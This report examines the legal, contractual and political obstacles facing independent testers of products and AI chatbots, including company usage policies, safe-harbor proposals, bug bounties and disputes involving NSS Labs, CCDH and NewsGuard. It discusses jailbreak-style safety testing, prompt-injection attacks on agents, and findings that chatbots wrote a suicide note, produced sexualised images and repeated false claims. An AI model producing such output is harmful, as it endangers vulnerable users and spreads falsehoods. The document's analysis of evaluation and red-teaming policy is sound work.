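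Freeman did not rule that vendors may agree among themselves to forbid tests. She also left open whether AMTSO qualified for a special protection for standards bodies, as it had claimed. The US Department of Justice had intervened to question that claim. NSS Labs filed a new complaint in October, then dropped the case on 3 December, a day before its reply to the vendors' latest objections was due, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), Symantec's law firm. Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* reports that AMTSO asked for its legal fees and did not get them.

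The part of antitrust law that NSS Labs relied on forbids agreements between companies, so it would not normally help an AI evaluator against a developer that wrote its benchmark clause alone. If several developers had similar clauses, the evaluator would still need evidence that they had agreed on them, because companies often copy each other's terms.

### Why NSS Labs closed

NSS Labs shut down on 15 October 2020, citing "Covid-related impacts" on its website. According to Lorek, more than 40 people lost their jobs without severance pay, six months after the company received a pandemic loan of between $1 million and $2 million.

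NSS Labs was in trouble before the pandemic. SearchSecurity obtained documents showing that a private equity firm, Consecutive, had quietly bought the company in October 2019 (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020). The sale left ordinary shares almost worthless. The founder, Bob Walder, received $4.03 for shares he valued at $290,000 or more. NSS Labs had also spent years on a monitoring product for businesses, but it never sold well.

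Former managers and staff gave several explanations for the closure, but most had not seen the accounts. In Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020), former chief executive Vikram Phatak blamed "internal strife" at Consecutive, and an employee thought its investors had run short of money. Walder doubted the pandemic was the main cause, because staff could test products remotely. Another former employee said that vendors, who supplied most of the revenue, had come to see the testing as unreliable.

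The lawsuits may have contributed to NSS Labs' closure. Some former employees told SearchSecurity that the antitrust suit was unwinnable and had probably cost a lot of money, but they did not know how much the company had spent on lawyers. The available evidence does not show that a vendor sued NSS Labs out of business. The company closed 17 months after CrowdStrike's suit ended, and nobody has published figures that separate the effect of its legal costs from the effects of its failed product, its sale and the pandemic.

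### Vendors that dropped the clause, and vendors that kept it

Some database companies have dropped their bans on publishing benchmark results. Databricks did so in November 2021, during a public dispute with its competitor Snowflake over whose product was faster. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) also announced a "DeWitt Embrace Clause", under which a competitor that tests Databricks waives its own ban on being tested. Plushcap's *DeWitt Clause, or Can You Benchmark a Database* reports that Snowflake made a similar change.

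Amazon's cloud division already had a similar term, quoted in Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020). A customer that benchmarks Amazon's services agrees that Amazon may test the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's own licence forbids it. Such a term does not burden an independent evaluator, because the evaluator has no product for Amazon to test.

SingleStore's *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking* gave a broader reason for dropping the clause: anyone should be able to test databases and discuss the results. PlanetScale, another database company, also announced a change to its terms in *Transparency in benchmarking*, where Dicken argued that fair tests help customers compare products and ask better questions. Both companies compete with much larger ones, so they also stand to gain from comparisons.

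Cube still describes the clause as common in licences for proprietary software. The clause's defenders have mainly argued that outsiders test old or badly configured versions and that competitors publish misleading figures. Kent Roberts, the top lawyer at Network Associates, told eWEEK that the clause was "a communications tool" for making sure reviewers spoke to the company.

The retracted Falcon test shows that bad configuration is a real problem, but a benchmark clause lets a vendor block accurate results as easily as faulty ones. While New York was investigating it, Network Associates replaced the ban in some of its products with a request that testers contact the company first to check that they had the right product and the current version. Such a check could have helped the Stanford researchers who tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product, provided that the company answered. It would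 have helped NSS Labs less, because CrowdStrike had refused to take part.

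## Testing AI models without the company's permission

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for ordinary users restrict the testing itself, by forbidding certain prompts and ways of collecting answers, but they contain no benchmark clause like Oracle's. A tester who breaks these rules could be sued but is much more likely to lose their account.

### What OpenAI permits

An evaluator that sends factual questions through OpenAI's API faces fairly low legal risk. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, expressly permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", which includes the test that produced the 59% hallucination rate.

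The same policies ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" but define neither phrase. An evaluator might regard a check for dangerous medical advice as benchmarking, while OpenAI might call it safety testing. The permission for benchmarking would not resolve this disagreement, because it appears among the rules on training rival models and may mean only that benchmarking does not break those rules. It is also unclear whether the ban covers uninvited tests of OpenAI's own models, the use of its models to test someone else's, or both. OpenAI's *Usage policies* already included this wording in October 2025.

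OpenAI can make exceptions for partners case by case. An evaluator that receives an exception has in effect moved to negotiated access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* acknowledges that the company also sets terms for confidentiality and publication under such access.

OpenAI's rules are stricter for the ChatGPT app than for the API. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid consumers from extracting output automatically, and its *Business terms* allow customers to extract data only through the APIs. An evaluator can therefore use a script to send 3,000 questions through the API without breaking the terms, but not through the app. The app can give different answers from the API because it adds its own instructions and features. An evaluator that wants to know what the public sees may have to paste in questions by hand, as the Stanford researchers did with legal software, or recruit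 volunteers, as Consumer Reports did for its Instacart study.

Some evaluators use intermediaries that sell access to many AI models. Since November, these intermediaries have needed OpenAI's approval, which makes them a less dependable way around a developer's refusal than the company through which NSS Labs got its copy of Falcon.

The November policies also restrict what evaluators can do with grades produced by OpenAI's models. Customers may not use the models to supply scores, rankings or corrections for training a substitute for them, even if someone else does the training. Artificial Analysis, which uses an OpenAI model to grade its factual test, can publish the scores as ordinary benchmarking, but selling the graded answers to Google as training material for Gemini would break the rule.

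### What Anthropic permits

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers both its chatbot and its API, forbids users to get past a model's restrictions by instructing it to produce harmful output, unless Anthropic has authorised this in advance. This is clearer than OpenAI's "unsolicited safety testing", but it leaves unclear whether the ban covers a tester who asks for something harmful, without trying to trick the model, to see whether it refuses. The policy states that running into a block is not in itself a violation, but it does not guarantee that a thousand such requests would be acceptable.

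Researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for access with adjusted safeguards. Someone studying harmful mental health advice would have to ask for individual permission.

Anthropic also prohibits users from getting around the guardrails or terms of other platforms. An evaluator that used Claude to write prompts for an unapproved safety test of a competitor's model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, could therefore break both companies' rules.

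Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the chatbot but not the API, restrict free trials to personal, non-commercial use. An evaluator that sells its reports should therefore pay for access, just as Consumers Union bought the loudspeakers it tested.

| What the tester does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary questions through the API | Allows it as benchmarking | Allows automated access with an API key |
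| Runs a script on the consumer chatbot | Forbids it | Forbids it without explicit permission |
| Tries to get harmful output past the safeguards | Forbids it, with case-by-case exceptions | Forbids it without prior authorisation |
| Trains its own grading model on the answers | Allows some classifiers if the tester does not distribute them | Forbids it without prior authorisation |
| Publishes accurate scores | Has no general ban | Has no express ban, but consumer terms mention "reputational harms" |

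The rule on grading models can conflict with the good practice of letting outsiders check how an evaluator grades. An evaluator may privately use a classifier trained on OpenAI's output to grade answers cheaply, but it can't release the classifier.

### Can the companies object to publication?

OpenAI's consumer terms give users ownership of the output, so the company would have trouble using copyright to stop an evaluator from printing a model's answers. Anthropic also assigns its rights in the output, but only to users who comply with its terms. This condition may matter little, because US copyright law requires a human author and Anthropic may therefore have no rights in the text.

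OpenAI's consumer terms require users to follow its *Sharing & publication policy*. In this policy, whose sample wording still refers to GPT-3, OpenAI welcomes research on weaknesses, safety problems and bias. It asks researchers to report safety and security issues immediately but does not claim a right to approve their papers. However, OpenAI also tells users not to share content on social media that breaks its content policy or may offend others. A researcher who finds that a model writes racist abuse would normally need to show some of it. OpenAI's welcome for research suggests that it would accept this, but the policy makes no explicit exception.

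OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) bar users from distributing ChatGPT's spoken answers as standalone audio recordings, which limits the evidence an evaluator can publish. An evaluator could publish a transcript, but readers could not use it to check a finding that the voice sounded flirtatious to a child.

Anthropic's consumer terms contain the broadest wording. They prohibit using the service in ways that Anthropic reasonably believes expose it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Any accurate but damaging test could fit that description. A tester could reply that the clause governs only how people use Claude, and that publication caused the harm. An individual reviewer, though probably not an organisation, might also argue that the Consumer Review Fairness Act voids the clause. Anthropic probably did not write the clause with evaluators in mind, but it should add an exception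 for truthful reviews.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids users to get around safety filters. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, so researchers can argue that their work qualifies, but they have no guarantee that Google will agree. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy made an exception for official red teams (groups that try to make a system misbehave to find its flaws) and for others with the company's approval. Under both policies, the company decides whether to make an exception for an uninvited tester.

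Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, the numerical values that determine how a model responds. Testers can download them and run the model on their own computers, so Meta can't stop the tests by closing an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason researchers did so much of their safety testing on Llama. Some contractual limits still apply. The Llama 2 licence, for example, ended a user's rights if the model's output became part of intellectual property litigation. Testing downloaded weights also leaves out the filters and other features that the public encounters in Meta's own chatbot.

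### The cost of losing an account

OpenAI's consumer terms let it suspend a user if it determines that their use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI". Anthropic's terms let it suspend access at any time without notice. Both companies have an appeals process, but neither promises to restore an account in time for a test to be useful.

An evaluator that lost its account unfairly would recover little. The consumer terms limit each company's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid over the previous 12 months for OpenAI or six months for Anthropic. Both companies also exclude lost profits. An evaluator that had paid $3,000 in that period could claim at most $3,000, even if losing its account made it miss the launch of a major model.

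OpenAI's consumer terms also require private arbitration for most disputes. An arbitrator's decision that OpenAI had wrongly banned a tester would not bind a court in the next case. OpenAI could still go to court for an order to stop unauthorised use. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, an option worth considering before an evaluator starts testing.

### The safe harbor proposal

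In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues asked AI companies to make two separate promises that would limit their power over testers acting in good faith.

The legal safe harbor was a promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, researchers who followed the company's published rules. The company would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no circumvention claim under section 1201 of copyright law, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

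A company could keep that promise and still close every critic's account, so the researchers also asked for a technical safe harbor. Under it, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research because the findings might hurt the company. It would also review research proposals through an independent process, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts suspended by mistake.

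In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had opened to them. They would report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The 90-day period comes from computer security, where it gives a company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. The delay makes little sense for a benchmark score, which attackers can't exploit. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a 90-day delay could have kept a finding about the older model secret until after its replacement was on sale. A safe harbor for AI should therefore distinguish instructions for causing harm from reports that a model performs badly.

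Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their policies for security researchers. A company embarrassed by a published finding could therefore decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith and deny them protection.

### How often companies suspended researchers

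Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but described the case of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote their proposal. Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, and also blocked credit cards and email addresses. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

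These accounts show that suspensions happened, but not how common they were. They came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who acknowledged that their sample was skewed. It left out people whom the terms had deterred from testing at all. It could also have exaggerated the problem, because researchers with a grievance had more reason to support the proposal. The authors also wrote that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

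Uncertainty can affect research even if suspensions are rare. Some researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder tests to avoid trouble, or shared findings only with friends. A researcher who uses one account for all her work could lose access to it because of a single risky experiment. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the proposal and published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), called company practices "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome".

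### Would misusers claim to be researchers?

Anyone caught asking a model for help with a crime could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues responded to this objection by arguing that a safe harbor should protect conduct, regardless of a person's title. Anyone who wanted its protection would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, including prompt reporting, so a fraudster who never reported anything would not qualify. The safe harbor would cover only civil claims by the company, so prosecutors could still bring charges.

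This answer works well for lawsuits, because a company normally has weeks or months to review what someone did before deciding whether to sue. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking how to make a weapon can't wait 90 days to see whether a report arrives.

Longpre and colleagues recognised this difficulty and suggested two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but give researchers a fair and open appeal.

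Advance approval is safer for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, but it could exclude journalists and small groups critical of the company that no university would vouch for. The company could also choose only friendly institutions. Appeals are open to more people but cause delays. A sensible arrangement would require advance approval only where the answers themselves could cause serious harm, and not for tests such as whether a chatbot gives bad dieting advice.

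### What companies have adopted

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which published the authors' summary, noted that Cohere, a Canadian developer, also allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API if testers properly disclosed the flaws they found. Cohere made no explicit legal promise.

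OpenAI's later ban on "unsolicited safety testing" fits poorly with its 2024 change. An academic could reasonably read the safe harbor as an invitation to test its models, but OpenAI could reply that it invited only the research its current programmes cover. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to its usage policies.

In March 2026 OpenAI also began paying for reports of some safety problems that do not count as security flaws. Its "Safety Bug Bounty" (OpenAI, 2026) covers AI agents that take harmful actions or leak a user's private information. An attack in which hidden text takes control of someone's agent qualifies only if it can be reproduced at least half the time. An attack that worked once in five attempts would not qualify, although it could affect many people if criminals used it widely.

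OpenAI's bounty excludes much of what independent evaluators study, including most cases in which someone gets a model to break its content rules, though the company sometimes runs private programmes on subjects such as biological risk. It may consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. It would be hard to show that a slight bias across thousands of answers meets those conditions.

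In 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, released the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise meant for any company to use. According to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, a company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and gives testers legal protection. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that researchers need to know that "doing the right thing won't put them at risk".

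A common text spares testers from interpreting a different policy for each company, but it protects them only from companies that adopt it. If a hospital adopts the framework for a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, the hospital can promise not to sue, but it cannot waive OpenAI's rights or stop OpenAI from closing a tester's account. The framework would help evaluators most if the large model developers adopted it, but the MSSP Alert article does not name any that had.

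Lawmakers could instead require such protection. The AI law California passed in September 2025 protected whistleblowers inside AI companies but gave outside testers no safe harbor, although Bommasani and colleagues had favored one.

### Computer-access law and the Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the information mainly to improve security or safety.

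The policy also said that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself enough for a federal charge. This helps AI evaluators whether or not their work counts as security research. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. It does not stop a company from suing under the same Act, or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

The threat of such a case can worry researchers even if no AI company ever wins one. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it relied on examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI argued in February 2024 that the newspaper had obtained these examples by hacking its product. This argument was part of OpenAI's defence, not a separate claim against the newspaper, but a researcher could still conclude that the company might also describe other unwelcome prompts as hacking.

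### The Copyright Office's refusal

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, can grant exemptions from section 1201, the ban on bypassing access controls. Researchers asked for one in the 2024 round so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of legal protection for such research.

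The Librarian refused the exemption, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasoning "actually good news". The Copyright Office had concluded that several common testing practices do not violate section 1201, including writing prompts that lead a model to break its rules and returning to a service after a suspension. On that reading, researchers did not need an exemption for these practices.

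A tester threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Copyright Office's reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't bind courts or protect the tester from other claims. Returning after a ban may not violate section 1201, but it can still breach the terms of service, and the *Power Ventures* decision shows how it could lead to a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Breaking encryption to study a model for reasons other than security probably still violates section 1201. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

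### Why protection for security research may not be enough

A security flaw lets someone do something they have no right to do. If a chatbot reveals one user's conversation to another, a tester who investigates is clearly doing security research. But no one gains unauthorized access when a chatbot gives women worse salary advice than men, invents a court ruling, or encourages a teenager with an eating disorder to eat less. In these cases, the software is working as its developer built it, and the person harmed is often the one using it.

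For this reason, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that tests for inaccuracy, discrimination and toxic output may fall outside both existing legal protections and the policies companies publish for people who report flaws. Industry analyst Rob Enderle told MSSP Alert that an AI "vulnerability" could include unintended bias. HackerOne's framework may lead companies to use the word in this wider sense, but prosecutors and judges could keep using the narrower one.

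How much this gap matters depends on the test. Evaluators can usually measure false statements or bias with ordinary questions that no company forbids, so they seldom need a special defence. Tests for harmful advice are riskier. To find out whether a chatbot will help a teenager hide an eating disorder, an evaluator has to pose as the teenager, which Anthropic or OpenAI could treat as a violation of its rules. Asking permission first reduces the risk, but it alerts the company to the test and lets it refuse.

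Some tests remain illegal even if a company's safe harbor allows them. For example, producing sexual images of children is a crime in many places regardless of the purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidance or create legal exceptions for responsible testing in such cases.

### Reporting one flaw to several companies

Safe harbors generally require testers to report what they find, which can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The forms had 7 to 53 fields and used different categories of harm. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Testers who found a flaw that affected several companies' models often had to fill out several forms, because developers rarely seemed to share reports with competitors.

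Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a single form to replace this work, after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It accepts reports of bias and false statements as well as security flaws. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. The system doesn't keep a central copy.

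FLARE-AI would make the duty to report much easier to meet, but it does not protect the reporter from being sued. A detailed report can increase that risk, since the company learns from it who broke its rules, when and how. Only three of the 12 existing systems accepted anonymous reports. Anthropic's did, but neither of OpenAI's two forms did. FLARE-AI also allows anonymity, but that is little use to an evaluator that plans to publish under its own name. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that questions of liability remained and called safe harbors "essential".

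### What the EU's code of practice promises

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a promise close to the one the researchers requested in 2024. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

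That chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible source of "systemic risk". Companies must have independent evaluators test such a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators.

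The companies promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. The usual period in computer security is roughly twice as long.

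The promise covers account closures as well as lawsuits and, unlike a company's own policy, it is part of a code that regulators can refer to. But it protects evaluators the company has accepted under its criteria, so a researcher who simply opens an account would have trouble relying on it. It also concerns large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so it probably would not protect an evaluator that publishes a hallucination rate or finds that a chatbot gives women worse salary advice.

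## Lawsuits and government action against two groups that test chatbots

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and NewsGuard publish the failures of named chatbots without asking AI companies for permission. The Center is a nonprofit that studies harmful online content and campaigns against it. NewsGuard is a company that rates the reliability of news sources and sells its ratings, partly to the advertising industry. Elon Musk's social media company, X, sued the Center, and the US government has acted against both groups. The disputes arose from the groups' work on social media and news, not their chatbot tests, but an organisation that tests only AI could face the same kinds of lawsuits and government action.

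### The Center's tests of ChatGPT and Grok

In October 2025 the Center compared OpenAI's GPT-5, then two months old, with the older GPT-4o. Its researchers gave both models the same 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). When they asked for a fictional suicide note addressed to the writer's parents, GPT-4o declined and GPT-5 wrote one.

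OpenAI replied that the results did not reflect changes it had made to ChatGPT in early October, including an updated model and parental controls. Amazon had made the same weak defence of its face analysis software. A better objection is that the Center sent its prompts through the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products. The ChatGPT app adds safeguards of its own, so the chatbot a teenager uses may behave differently from the model the Center tested.

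The comparison between the two models is also weaker than it looks, because the meaning of an 11-prompt gap depends on how many prompts only one model failed. If GPT-5 alone failed 13 and GPT-4o alone failed two, the gap would be convincing. If the split was 40 to 29, the gap could easily be chance. The gap does not affect the finding that both models gave harmful answers to more than four in ten prompts, but that finding depends on what the Center counted as harmful.

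In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images made by Grok, the chatbot available inside X and made by Musk's AI company xAI. The Center's *We will not be silenced* (2026) estimates that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 depicting children. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be roughly 20% too high or too low. The Center did not examine the users' prompts, so it could not tell how many of the images altered a photograph of a real person without consent.

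### NewsGuard's test of ten chatbots

For a year, NewsGuard regularly tested ten chatbots but published only their combined results. For its August 2025 test, it published each chatbot's results by name. It tested every chatbot on ten false claims that were spreading online, presenting each claim in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it.

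| Chatbot | Answers repeating a false claim, out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 17 | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 47% |
| ChatGPT | 12 | 40% |
| Meta AI | 12 | 40% |
| Copilot | 11 | 37% |
| Mistral | 11 | 37% |
| Grok | 10 | 33% |
| You.com | 10 | 33% |
| Gemini | 5 | 17% |
| Claude | 3 | 10% |
| All ten | 105 of 300 | 35% |

The test gave each chatbot 30 prompts built from only ten claims, so most of this ranking is unreliable. The results are fairly good evidence that Claude did better than ChatGPT, but not that Perplexity did worse than Grok.

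NewsGuard emphasised that the combined rate had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. Part of the increase came from chatbots answering more often, as the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share in which they corrected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the rate of false answers rose from 26% to 35%.

In a similar NewsGuard test from March 2025, chatbots repeated Russian propaganda about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and two other academics objected that two-thirds of the prompts either tried to provoke a falsehood or presented one as fact. In their own test of four chatbots, only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation. NewsGuard's harder prompts are still useful, because propagandists use chatbots and ordinary people ask leading questions. But readers can learn little from a combined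 rate about how chatbots answer neutral questions, so NewsGuard should name each chatbot and give its results separately for each type of prompt.

### Why X sued for breach of contract

X sued the Center in July 2023, nine months after Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. The suit concerned the Center's research on what people had posted on X, not Grok or any other AI model.

*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) describes three publications that X objected to. In 2021 the Center reported that 12 people were responsible for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media. In November 2022 it disputed Musk's claim that hate speech on Twitter had fallen. In February 2023 it estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated would bring Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue.

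The Center had collected the ten accounts' posts with a program called SNScrape, which uses Twitter's search function. It had accepted Twitter's terms of service when it opened an account in 2019, and these forbade "scraping" without permission but did not define the word. X also complained that the Center had used Brandwatch, an analytics service with a licence for Twitter's data. The Center was not a Brandwatch customer, and X alleged that the Center had borrowed a login from the European Climate Foundation, which had no right to share it.

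X accused the Center of choosing data selectively to make false claims, but did not plead defamation or product disparagement. For those claims, it would have had to prove falsity and, since X is almost certainly a public figure, actual malice. It would probably also have had to give the Center its internal records on hate speech. A contract claim avoided these difficulties because truth is no defence to it.

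X still sought the kind of damages that a plaintiff would seek in a disparagement suit. It alleged that at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing the Center's publications, that at least five more had put off planned campaigns, and that it had lost tens of millions of dollars. It also claimed more than $5,000 for investigating how the Center got the data, enough to meet the minimum loss under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

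### Why the judge dismissed the suit

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole case in March 2024 and did not let X amend its complaint. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" and applied California's anti-SLAPP law to the state-law claims.

The contract claim failed because collecting public posts had not caused the damages X sought. X itself said that advertisers left because of what the Center published. Breyer also thought that nobody opening a Twitter account in 2019 could have foreseen that scraping ten users' posts would cost the company tens of millions of dollars. In his view, X wanted compensation for harm to its reputation without having to prove defamation. The appeals court in *Food Lion* had refused a supermarket's similar request 25 years earlier.

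The computer-access claim failed because the Act covers technological harm, such as damage to systems or data, not the money X spent finding out what the Center had done. Breyer also rejected the claims over Brandwatch's contracts. The only reference to Brandwatch he could find in the February 2023 report was to an article on its website about advertising prices.

X appealed, arguing that Breyer had turned a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" into a case about free speech, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. X said its real concern was data security. The Center answered that X was suing over critical reports, whatever legal labels it used, as MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* reports. Civil liberties groups supported the Center, arguing that courts should not enforce terms of service to shut down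 research in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and had not decided it by early December, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*.

The decision will matter to evaluators because some AI companies' terms also forbid automated collection. Suppose an evaluator uses a script to put 3,000 questions to the ChatGPT app, and a large customer leaves OpenAI after reading the results. Under Breyer's reasoning, OpenAI could close the evaluator's account but could not recover the lost business by suing for breach of contract. If X wins on this point, OpenAI could try to recover the loss without disputing the results. Evaluators that crash a service or leak confidential material would be at risk either way, because the company's loss would then come from the breach itself.

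Disclosing its methods helps an evaluator defend against a defamation claim, but it can also supply evidence for other claims. The Center's report named SNScrape, and X quoted that passage as proof that the Center had broken X's terms.

### The attempt to deport Imran Ahmed

Imran Ahmed, the Center's British founder and chief executive, lives in Washington as a permanent resident, and his wife and child are US citizens. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on him and four other Europeans. The Trump administration accused them of working to censor speech or to burden American technology companies with unfair regulation. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Feds From Detaining Hate Speech Researcher* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio describing the group as "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex".

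A permanent resident does not need a visa to stay in the country, so the government also relied on a law that allows deportation on foreign policy grounds. Ahmed sued on Christmas Eve, arguing that the government was punishing him for research and advocacy (JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*). The next day Judge Vernon Broderick in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

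The government had some basis for calling Ahmed a campaigner. X said in its complaint that the Center had demanded that platforms remove certain users and urged companies to stop advertising. But asking a private company to change what it publishes is speech, and the Center had no power to make X comply.

Ahmed's case was part of a wider policy, announced by Rubio in 2025, of restricting visas for foreigners he considered complicit in censoring Americans. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include academics and journalists, argued that the policy had grown into a campaign against noncitizens who work on misinformation, fact-checking or content moderation. On 14 July, in *CITR v Rubio* (2026), a federal court in Washington blocked the government from enforcing the policy while the coalition's case continues.

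Ahmed nevertheless lost his own case on 8 September. Judge Loretta Preska, who had taken it over, wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She was probably referring to a July decision about Mohsen Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian activist and permanent resident whom the government also wanted to deport. The appeals court thought Mahdawi's challenge belonged in immigration court (Sundaram, 2026, *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention*).

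According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Preska criticized the government's reasons, remarking that Rubio had, "without a hint of irony", called deporting Ahmed for his advocacy necessary to protect American freedom of expression. She kept the ban on detaining him for five business days so that he could appeal, and the Center asked her to extend the ban.

### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

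The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became its chairman, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media, possibly violating antitrust law. He also thought it treated major left-leaning outlets too leniently. In May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The agency asked for records about the company's ratings, methods, journalism and communications, and for the names of its employees and of everyone it had rated since 2018.

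NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and held at least ten meetings with FTC staff, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The staff kept asking for more. In January 2026 NewsGuard petitioned the FTC to cancel the demand, and the FTC refused in March.

NewsGuard denied favouring the left, pointing out that it scored Fox News above MSNBC and the conservative *Daily Caller* above the liberal *Daily Kos* (NewsGuard, 2026). The company picked these pairs itself, so they do not prove that its ratings are neutral overall, but they are evidence against the charge that it simply marks conservative outlets down.

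The FTC also acted through NewsGuard's customers. Advertising agencies buy space for many brands at once, and some used NewsGuard's ratings to decide which websites to avoid. In 2025 Omnicom, one of the largest agencies, needed the FTC's approval to buy a competitor for $13.5 billion. The FTC alleged that agencies had coordinated on which sites to avoid, which could reduce those sites' income (FTC, 2025). Its final order therefore barred Omnicom from refusing to advertise with publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless a client expressly asked it to.

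In April 2026 three more agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar terms. Their settlement also stopped them from directing clients' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or a publisher's journalistic standards, unless a client explicitly requested it. NewsGuard's ratings cover both. The company can still sell its ratings to individual brands, which can tell their agencies to use them. But the agencies can no longer apply the ratings to all clients by default, and brands that haven't heard of NewsGuard are unlikely to request them.

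The government can legitimately use competition law to stop rival agencies from agreeing on a boycott, but this does not justify stopping a single agency from deciding for itself that a rating is useful. The exception for clients' requests softens the restriction, but an agency still needs special permission to act on a judgement about accuracy.
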